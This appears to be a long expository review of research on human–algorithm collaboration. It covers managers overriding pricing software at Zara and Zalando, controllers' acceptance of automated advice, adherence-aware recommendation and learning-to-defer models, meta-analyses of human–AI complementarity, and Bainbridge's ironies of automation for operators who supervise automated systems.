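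The managers' overrides followed the old rule. The chance of an override rose by about one percentage point for each extra week that a group of products would take to sell out. The managers' screens still prominently showed the expected sell-out date, which may have kept their attention on stock.

Workload had opposite effects on the two groups. With each additional price to set within a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 points more likely to override the software, falling back on a familiar rule. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to override it, though this effect was only weakly significant. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest, without testing the idea, that managers of Zara's own stores felt more pressure to prove themselves because they all worked at headquarters, where colleagues could compare them.

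In a customer service experiment with about 400 participants, Snyder, Keppler and Leider found that people were reluctant to use an algorithm's recommendations to make fast decisions, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*. How quickly they adopted a recommendation depended on how much they trusted the algorithm's accuracy and how much work was waiting. A company's staff could therefore follow most recommendations but save little time, because they consider each one at length before accepting it.

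Zara tried to raise adherence by changing what managers saw. In summer 2011 it began showing them the measure the software maximised, which was revenue as a percentage of the initial stock's full-price value. This had no clear effect. A year later it added each manager's own figure for the same week a year earlier. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 points relative to managers in Zara's own stores.

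After receiving the new screens, franchise managers who had followed the software least increased their adherence by 15 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by almost 5. All managers received the screens at once, so this was not a randomised trial. Some of the change may be chance, since managers with unusually low or high adherence in one season tend to be closer to average in the next. Even so, the result suggests that managers could not make sense of the revenue figure until they had something to compare it with.

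### Predicting which overrides will fail

Some overrides are much better than others, which an average can hide. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets discounts and managers can override it, but only to lower prices. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that managers overrode about 7% of daily prices during the study period. Managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm may miss, but they set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm adjusts it to each market.

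The researchers ranked overrides by comparing the profit margins that the company's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. They ran two experiments in which the company blocked some overrides. Managers in the first experiment did not know about it.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | About 33,000 | About 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
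| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Overrides blocked | Those ranked in the bottom half | All |
| Effect on price | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No clear change |

The right-hand column shows the effects for products whose prices managers had tried to change. The 237% profit increase is so large mainly because these products had been earning very little at the managers' prices.

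Huelden and colleagues divided the overrides in the second experiment by predicted quality and found that blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase profit, but the increase was not statistically significant. The company could therefore identify many of the good overrides before they took effect.

This is surprising if good overrides depend on knowledge that the software lacks, because the software's own forecasts produced the ranking. The researchers propose an explanation based on the pricing algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum week-to-week price change, which a manager can exceed. When the forecast also favours the manager's price, her override may help by relaxing a limit that is too strict for that product, so her authority to exceed it may matter as much as her knowledge.

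Both experiments were short for judging the effects of a discount. Managers often cut prices to clear excess stock, and two weeks may be too little time to show what happens to clothes left unsold at the end of the season.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

In shops, a manager and an algorithm may disagree because they have different information. A European air traffic project called MUFASA removed that difference by giving controllers their own earlier decisions as advice. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) describes an experiment with 16 professional controllers, who first resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft by hand. Later, the controllers received what they believed was automated advice on similar traffic. Some of the advice repeated their own solutions, with the situations disguised so that the controllers would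 not recognise them, and some took a different approach.

Controllers more often accepted advice that matched their own style, and they agreed with it more and responded to it faster. But they still rejected about 25% of the recommendations that repeated their own solutions.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied why people accept or reject automated advice. Their 14 Swedish participants, most of them trainees, each resolved the same conflict by hand four times. The conflict involved two aircraft crossing at right angles at the same height. Two weeks later, the participants received advice on how to resolve it.

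| Possible reason for rejection | Participants | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers vary their own solutions | 14 | Compare the four solutions each person produced by hand | 10 were fully consistent by at least one of four definitions |
| They mark down advice from a machine | 5 experienced controllers | Say that the advice comes from a controller or from automation | They accepted 19 of 20 recommendations |
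| They cannot see why the advice makes sense | 9 trainees | Show the available manoeuvres at one speed or at all speeds at once | They accepted 26 of 36, with no difference between displays |

The middle test could not detect a bias against machines because the controllers accepted almost all the advice. Some said afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. They rated the solutions labelled as human as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions labelled as machine-generated were identical. Trainees said the fuller display made the advice easier to understand, but they were no more likely to accept it. They accepted slightly more of the matching recommendations (14 of 18) than of the others (12 of 18).

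The best-supported explanation is that controllers are inconsistent, though the evidence is indirect. Seven people consistently steered the first aircraft they handled behind the other, four consistently steered it in front, and three did each twice. Suppose a controller uses her favourite solution three times out of four when she has no advice. If she accepts only advice that matches what she would have done anyway, she will reject that solution a quarter of the time it is recommended, even if she has no objection to automation.

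How style is defined also matters. Steering one aircraft to the right, behind the other, can produce the same final arrangement as steering the other in front. A controller who cares about which aircraft passes first would accept either, while one who always turns aircraft to the right would reject one of them. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that the original experiment may have matched the wrong feature of some controllers' solutions.

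Salespeople's own judgment also varies from one decision to the next. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes a model that learns how each salesperson at a business-to-business company has set prices, then applies that person's approach consistently. According to the thesis *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, the model's prices usually led to higher profits than the salesperson's, but people did better with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. A salesperson who overrides such a model departs from her own usual practice, which may be a mistake in an ordinary sale but sensible in an unusual one.

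### Personal advice and safety margins

A later project, MAHALO, compared personal advice with two alternatives. For *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and used data from 32. The controllers first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Weeks later, they received advice that followed their own habits, the habits of the group, or an algorithm the researchers called "optimal", which tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest possible detour.

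Controllers' preferences for different kinds of advice varied between conflicts. In one Italian conflict, they agreed more with the optimal advice than with the personal advice. In one Swedish conflict, they preferred optimal and personal advice to group advice, and in the other they preferred personal and group advice to optimal advice.

The personal advice was less personal than its name implies, because the researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller. They instead built the advice from patterns in six solutions to each conflict. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how far apart they kept the two aircraft.

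The distance between the aircraft explained some of the mixed results. The optimal advice was designed to keep aircraft about 7 or 8 nautical miles apart in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden. Controllers who preferred a distance closer to this target tended to respond more favourably, although the difference was significant in only some comparisons.

Explanations did not make the advice more acceptable overall. The fullest version showed the possible manoeuvres and stated the distance the advice aimed for. Controllers who preferred a different distance tended to accept the advice less often and change it more often when they could see its target, presumably because the disagreement was obvious. This result is useful to a designer who wants informed decisions, even though it lowers adherence.

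### Tips that are hard to put into practice

A controller can carry out a recommended turn immediately, but some advice is more general, and the recipient has to work out how to apply it over a series of decisions. Lee and Sinchaisri's *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* describes a game in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested such advice. Players assigned kitchen staff to chop, cook and plate burgers, aiming to finish in as few time steps as possible. Partway through, the chef left, and the players had to manage with a sous-chef and a slower server.

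An algorithm that had analysed earlier games advised that the server should cook twice, while earlier players most often suggested once. Depending on the round, 24–48% of those who received the algorithm's tip followed it, compared with 83–88% of those who received the earlier players' tip. Yet 19% of the algorithm's group found the best solution in the final round, compared with fewer than 1% in the other groups.

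The two tips gave different advice, so these figures do not show that people distrusted the algorithm. The server needed 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef only 8, so the algorithm's tip to have the server cook twice looked like a mistake. The simpler tip, to have the server cook once, was also nearly as good if players used it well. Its best possible result was 35 steps, compared with 34 for the algorithm's tip.

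Lee and Sinchaisri analysed comments from 247 people who had received the algorithm's tip. They then ran the game with 60 more people. In the new group, 65% said the tip felt counterintuitive, 57% said trying it had led to bad results and 47% found it difficult to apply. More than half worried that experimenting would reduce their pay.

Players' intentions predicted their actions poorly. In the first two rounds after the chef left, intending to follow the tip was not significantly linked to having the server cook twice, and in the last two the link was weak. So some players tried to follow the advice but failed. Others ignored it at first but turned to it when their own approach stopped working. A count of accepted and rejected tips would not identify either group.

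### Dislike of algorithms and the wish for control

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject useful advice because it comes from an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term in 2015 to describe how people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Other laboratory studies have found the opposite. According to the review by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, aversion is stronger in subjective tasks and uncertain conditions, but in other settings people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, sometimes even when the algorithm is wrong.

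A convincing test of aversion to algorithms must keep the advice the same and change only its apparent source. None of the company trials did this, so their override rates are weak evidence of aversion. The air traffic study did, but it had only five participants, who accepted nearly all the advice. In interviews with Huelden and colleagues, Zalando's managers said they distrusted the algorithm partly because they could not see how it worked. They might also distrust a colleague who did not explain their reasoning. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, an engineer repeatedly overrides good software simply because she sees only some of its results.

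It is easier to show that people want control. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2016 that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could make small changes to its output. Such small changes can do little to improve the result, so people seem to value the freedom to make them for its own sake.

But small changes can have other causes. Controllers in the MAHALO experiment often adjusted a recommended heading by a few degrees before accepting it. In one Swedish conflict, with the fullest explanation on display, the median reduction in separation was about 1 nautical mile among controllers whose preferred distance was close to the optimal advice, and more than 3 among those who preferred a very different distance. A preference for a particular distance would explain the second group's larger changes, whereas a general wish to take part would not.

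## When a joint decision is better or worse than either partner alone

A controller who adjusts a recommended heading by a few degrees changes a single manoeuvre. But many recommendations are steps in a longer plan, and some steps do harm unless the next one follows, so an operator who carries out only part of a good plan can do worse than one who ignores it.

### Following part of a plan

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet built a mathematical model of this problem. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation. At each step, the operator follows the recommended policy with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what she usually does:

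policy carried out = θ · (recommended policy) + (1 − θ) · (usual policy)

Suppose a dispatcher routes a train through two junctions and can send it north or south at each. Going north twice earns 10 points and going south twice earns 8. One of each earns nothing, because the train ends up on the wrong line. The dispatcher's habit is to go south both times, while the software recommends north both times. She follows both recommendations with probability θ² and neither with probability (1 − θ)², so the average result is

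10θ² + 8(1 − θ)²

A dispatcher's average score exceeds the 8 points she would earn without the software only if θ, the share of recommendations she follows, is above 0.89. If she follows 80% of them, she averages 6.7 points, even though every recommendation belongs to the best plan.

The software can do better by reacting to her first choice. It recommends north at the first junction, then whichever direction matches the one she took. If she went south, the second recommendation agrees with her habit, and she is sure of 8 points. The average becomes

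10θ² + 8(1 − θ)

which beats 8 when θ is above 0.8.

| Adherence level | Always advise north | Advise north, then match | Always advise south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 0.85 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Below 0.8, the software should recommend the worse route, because she will at least complete it.

To find the best advice for a given θ, the software works backwards. Once the train has gone north, advising north again is worth 10θ points, since she may still turn south. Once it has gone south, the rest of the journey is worth 8. Advising north at the first junction therefore makes sense only if 10θ is more than 8. The general formula for the value of a situation s is

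V(s) = max over a of [θ · Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) · Q(s, usual action)]

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a plus the expected value of the situation it leads to, with later rewards discounted. This is an ordinary planning problem in which the effects of each recommendation are blended with those of the operator's habit, so standard algorithms can solve it.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that advice computed in this way never does worse on average than the operator's usual policy. They also prove that ignoring θ can do unlimited harm. For any adherence level between 0 and 1, there are problems in which partly following the ideal plan does worse than the usual policy by an arbitrarily large amount.

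In the junction example, suppose a mixed route loses 1,000 points because it blocks the line for hours. A dispatcher who follows 99% of the advice to go north then averages about −10, compared with 8 if she follows her habit and 10 if she follows the full plan. Even advice that adapts to her first choice averages about zero. The plan puts her in a situation that she would normally avoid, where her habits lead to bad results. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of a doctor who starts a new treatment that she is not used to prescribing.

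These are worst cases, and the simulated losses were smaller. In a problem about when to repair a machine, ideal advice earned up to 13.34% less than the best advice for the actual adherence level if the operator's habit was never to repair, and up to about 4% less if her habit was to repair the machine once it broke down. When each decision affects only its own result, as with separate boxes in a warehouse, partial adherence reduces the benefit of good advice but does not change which advice is best.

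### When the software does not know the operator

The calculation needs a value for θ. In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) have the software estimate θ by counting how often the operator follows its recommendations, while it also learns which actions produce good results. They assume that she has exactly one habitual action in each situation and that the software already knows it. Otherwise the software could not distinguish a followed recommendation from an ordinary choice.

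Adherence is hard to measure when the recommendation matches the dispatcher's habit. If the software estimates θ at 0.7 and therefore advises south, she goes south whether or not she is paying attention to it. Counting these cases as adherence would inflate the estimate, but if they are left out, the software gets no data on whether she would now accept the northern route unless it occasionally recommends it.

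A single θ also treats overrides as random, although they depend on the advice. At Alibaba, for example, easier packing instructions led to fewer departures. In *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024) model an operator whose reading of the situation and self-confidence change over time. The software cannot observe these directly, so it infers them from her actions and chooses the advice with the best expected outcome given how she is likely to react. The paper also proves limits on how much performance suffers when the software's model of her is only approximately right.

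However, their framework assumes that the operator never has more information than the software. That excludes the merchant who has heard from a supplier about demand for a new part, and the dispatcher who knows about the ferry. People can improve on the recommended plan's average result only when the plan has a flaw.

Suppose that going north and then south in fact earns 30 points, because of a connection missing from the software's model. A dispatcher who follows half of the advice to go north now averages 12 points, more than if she followed all or none of it. But she has gained by accident, and to gain reliably she would have to know when to depart from the plan.

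### What complementarity requires

A human and a machine achieve *complementarity* when they do better together than the better of the two does alone. When they choose between two existing answers, this requires them to make different errors and to have some way to tell whose judgment to use.

A medical experiment shows how a pair can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant built on a language model that cites its sources, and could change their minds. The study's counts imply the following results:

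| Who was right at first | Decisions | Physician's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

Physicians did better with the assistant CORA than alone, but worse than CORA did by itself. They were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with its help, while CORA's own answers were right 87.5% of the time. Someone who always knew whether to believe the physician or CORA would have been right 94% of the time. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors but failed to benefit from 67 of its right answers.

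An obvious way to choose between two partners' judgments is to follow the more confident one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can fail even when both partners are perfectly calibrated. Suppose software and a grid operator each estimate the chance that a power line will overload. Both are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the lines to which each gives an 80% chance do overload, as do 40% of the lines to which each gives a 40% chance.

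| Lines | Software's estimate | Operator's estimate | Lines that overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

Each partner alone predicts an overload when its estimate is above 50%, and each is correct for 70 of the 100 lines. When they disagree, the partner with the 80% estimate is more confident than the one with the 40% estimate, but is always wrong. Following the more confident partner therefore gives the correct prediction for only 60 lines, as does averaging the two estimates.

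Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that any fixed rule for turning such estimates into a yes-or-no decision will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate partner, unless the rule practically always follows the same partner. This can happen because each partner's overall accuracy is known, but not its accuracy when the two disagree.

A record of both partners' past estimates and the outcomes provides the missing information. In the example, it would show that lines on which they disagree never overload. Predicting "no overload" for those would be right for 80 lines out of 100, better than either partner alone. The theorem's only other exception applies when one partner normally decides and the other steps in only when it is certain. If that certainty is always justified, stepping in can do no harm.

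### Learning when to defer

Some algorithms use a joint record to decide which cases to hand to a person, an approach that researchers call *learning to defer*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the rule with the fewest expected errors is to defer if

P(person is right | case) ≥ P(software's best answer is right | case)

The software should compare the person's chance of being right with its own, given what it can observe about the case. If consulting her has a cost, her advantage must be at least as large. Suppose she would be right on 88% of similar cases and the software on 85%. Deferring to her is worthwhile if her time is worth two percentage points of accuracy, but not if it is worth five.

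The software learns from past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the software can give, and the training method rewards it for that answer whenever the person was right. They prove that with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, this training leads to the rule above.

Training the software for accuracy, estimating the person's accuracy separately and comparing the two to decide who handles each case can give a worse result than training the software together with the rule that assigns cases. Mozannar and Sontag describe an example with two groups of cases, in which the expert is always right about the larger group. A simple model trained on all the cases has to fit both groups and does badly on each. If the model and the rule are trained together, the rule can send the larger group to the expert,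 and the model only has to fit the smaller one. The software that works best with a person may therefore be less accurate overall than the best software working alone.

Expert answers are hard to collect, so *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) generates artificial ones from a small number of real ones. In its tests, the combined system was consistently more accurate than either the software or the expert alone. On one set of photographs, with a strong simulated expert, it was almost 13 percentage points more accurate than the software, which scored 76.3% alone. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) handles changes in which experts are available. Its method sent pictures to better-suited experts instead of choosing at random.

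Working operators are harder to model than simulated experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis does not cover experts whose behaviour changes. But deferral may change how people behave, since a controller who receives only the difficult cases is doing a different job from the one she did when the software recorded her decisions.

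A further problem in optimisation is that a timetable, unlike a photograph, usually has no correct label. A railway can only estimate the delays that a rejected plan would have caused, and a deferral rule trained on those estimates will inherit any error in the simulator that produced them.

Hospitals may prefer a simpler rule. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed that AI should read the X-rays on which it is confident and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when unsure. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance did not improve accuracy on average, although the AI alone outperformed most of them. The radiologists had given its output too little weight. Letting AI read some X-rays alone would avoid that problem, but Peng and colleagues' result means that the AI's confidence alone does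 not guarantee a gain. A hospital would need to check how its own radiologists perform on the X-rays that the AI reads confidently.

### What the experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard reference on how often complementarity occurs. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, and combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation and corrects for small samples, so a value of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation.

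| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in tasks that create open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … where people alone did better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where AI alone did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

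AI helped people on average, but the better partner working alone would have done better still. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant.

Two experiments with the same design illustrate the last two rows. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This ability would matter in almost all the systems they studied, because a person made the final decision in over 95% of them.

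Comparing the joint decision with the better partner's makes complementarity slightly harder to find. When an experiment measures two partners imprecisely, the one that appears better has often been lucky, which sets the standard too high. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular control room. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

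Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since covered generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and regularly update. The October 2026 version of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks this loss to −0.20.

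The loss is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so this is not good evidence that it is growing. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In 2024, the researchers had recommended trying this, as only three of their experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. The newer finding is a correlation, and may arise because tasks that divide easily also suit joint work.

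People seem to gain more when they can talk to the AI than when they only receive its advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, the participants were right 55.5% of the time. They improved by an estimated 24 percentage points in conversation with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, and by 16 points with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39% alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

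Riedl and Weidmann also applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanations but could not reply. These people achieved 21–38% of the gain available from always choosing the right partner. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone.

A conversation can produce an answer that neither partner had at the start, which is impossible when a person can only accept or reject advice. Part of the gain may also come from the AI getting several attempts, since a user can rephrase a question or ask for a check. The people who did best alone were not always those who did best with AI. People whose messages showed a better grasp of what the AI knew gained more from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. Both models tested are much weaker than current ones, and a stronger model would make fewer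 errors for people to correct.

In most medical trials, physicians with AI do better than physicians alone, but not clearly better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. In another, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. The third, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), compared having the AI give the first opinion with having it give the second. Physicians did better with either approach than with conventional resources, but neither approach was clearly better than the AI alone.

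The order of work may still matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner finished and handed over to the other. Full complementarity was again less common than expected.

### Whether accuracy is the right test

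Some researchers argue that joint decisions should not be compared with those of AI alone, because nobody intends to let the AI decide alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* holds that the relevant question is whether physicians perform better with AI than without it, which also fits legal requirements for human oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept that this comparison is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

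Comparing physicians' decisions with and without an assistant is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy one under the present rules. It cannot help a regulator decide whether to change those rules, because it leaves out any accuracy lost by giving physicians the final say. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, that loss was about five percentage points compared with using CORA's answers directly.

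A person may also be there to stop rare disasters, which barely affect average accuracy. Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions a year, ten of which are disastrous errors that each cause 10,000 units of damage. A supervisor stops half of the disasters but also wrongly overrides 2% of the other decisions, causing 1 unit of damage each time. Accuracy falls by about two percentage points, but she prevents 50,000 units of damage and causes about 2,000. She would still prevent more damage than she caused if she stopped only one disaster in 40.

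The argument for keeping people as a safeguard against rare disasters depends on their stopping at least some of them, and ordinary experiments can't show whether they would. If one decision in every 10,000 led to disaster, a study of 736 decisions would probably contain no disasters. The meta-analyses therefore give little evidence for or against keeping people in this role.

Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that people are more likely to miss a machine's error when its sources seem to support it. When CORA gave a wrong answer that its sources did not seem to support, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When the sources did seem to support the wrong answer, physicians who had started with the right one kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already persuaded may have judged the sources more generously. Still,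 a supervisor who reliably catches errors that look wrong may miss a disastrous one if the evidence for it is convincing.

Letting a dispatcher override only the plans she is certain are wrong would avoid most of the loss of accuracy. She can be certain, for example, when a plan sends two trains towards each other on a single track. But this restriction would not help with faulty plans that look plausible.

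Accountability is a separate reason for keeping a person involved, and accuracy does not measure it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that clinicians interviewed by Hassan and colleagues regarded the power to override AI as a non-negotiable safety feature. In learning to defer, the software decides which cases a person sees. The method can improve accuracy but still leave her answerable for decisions she could not influence, as with the dispatcher who may intervene only after an alert.

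## Watching an automated system and taking over from it

A person who supervises an automated system to prevent rare disasters has to notice that something is wrong and then do the work herself. Automation weakens both abilities, as Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, drawing mainly on process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate tasks because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These include watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. An operator is *out of the loop* when she no longer has the knowledge of the system's current state or the practised skill needed to take over.

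### Skill and knowledge without practice

Bainbridge begins with manual skill. An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, overcorrects and makes the temperature swing around the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the process like a beginner. If the temperature starts to swing, she may not know whether the cause is a fault or her own corrections. She is also probably taking over because something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

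Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. To deal with an unfamiliar fault, an operator must understand the process well enough to devise a response. She develops that understanding by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. In 1983 many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on skills that later generations would not have.

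Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested both kinds of ability in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Their 16 airline pilots had an average of almost 18,000 hours of flying time. All had learned to fly and navigate without automation, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows the pilot how to steer.) None practised navigating by radio beacons alone. The pilots did the following tasks without the automation that normally helps with them:

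| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Keep to an assigned course on arrival | 47 of 48 |
| Keep to an assigned altitude on arrival | 43 of 48 |
| Keep to an assigned speed on arrival | 41 of 48 |
| Set the final approach course | 12 of 16 |
| Find the point at which to abandon the landing | 9 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 10 of 16 |
| Diagnose a lagging altimeter | 13 of 16 |
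| Diagnose a wrong heading indicator | 9 of 16 |
| Handle false airspeed readings without setting off the stall warning | 1 of 16 |

The first three rows are close to the pilots' results with the autopilot on, which were 48, 47 and 44 out of 48. Navigation was much worse, and only one pilot completed it without an error. The results fit a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, in which pilots who did not fly for four months kept most of their control skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight. These findings support Bainbridge's argument about knowledge better than her argument about manual skill, at least for people who once learned the skill thoroughly.

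Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so some of the errors may reflect tasks that were always hard. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

### Building the current picture

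A skilled operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. According to Bainbridge, operators keep in mind conclusions they have drawn from the readings, rather than the readings themselves, such as that a tank will be full in ten minutes and the pump must be stopped before then. Operators need time to reach these conclusions, and those in manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. An operator who suddenly has to take over must act knowing much less about the state of the process.

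This preparation takes up part of the time available for a decision. In the earlier power grid example, the operator had to decide by 14:08. If she needs 15 minutes to understand the state of the grid, she has to start by 13:53, and if she needs 30, by 13:38. If an alarm first alerts her at 14:00, she has eight minutes and will have to choose a switching operation before she knows what else it might affect.

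People who control a system by hand also detect its failures better than people who monitor automatic control, as Wickens and Kessel found in experiments described in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017). One reason may be that automatic control can hide a developing fault, an effect Bainbridge calls camouflage. If a tank starts to leak, an automatic valve opens wider and keeps the level steady. The display looks normal until the valve can open no further, and then the level drops. An operator working the valve by hand would notice that she kept having to open it further.

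Operators may not realise how much awareness of the situation they have lost. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports that drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, yet recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving. However, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of partly automated driving found many more glances away from the road while others did not.

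It is also uncertain how much an operator's *situation awareness* affects performance. The term covers seeing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate link between awareness and performance, so awareness only partly predicts how well an operator will do.

### Attention to a quiet display

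Bainbridge considered it impossible for an operator to stay ready by watching the process continuously, citing experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. After about half an hour, she wrote, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Judging whether a computer's decisions are good is harder still, as a later section explains.

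Casner and colleagues measured attention by asking the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time on autopilot, 11.7% when steering by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% when flying with neither. Pilots on autopilot still paid considerable attention to the flight, although the regular questions may have helped to keep them alert.

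Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following what the automation did and so had lost the skills involved. But the pilots may instead have been less attentive during the test. Results from 16 people tested on a single day are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

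Monitoring can also be unpleasant work. Bainbridge described a job that is very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility requires. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual, which kept them in practice.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. If a plant's automation fails once every five years and five crews share the shifts equally, each crew will face a failure about once every 25 years. Almost all of a crew's practice must then come from training, but instructors cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore wanted training for such faults to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.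 She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

### Whether more automation makes recovery worse

Bainbridge mostly compared automatic with manual control. Later researchers asked whether the problem grows with the *degree of automation*, which rises when a machine does more within one stage of a task or takes over later stages. In an example from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, an alarm that identifies a particular critical situation is more automated than a general alarm, and a system that also recommends a response is even more automated.

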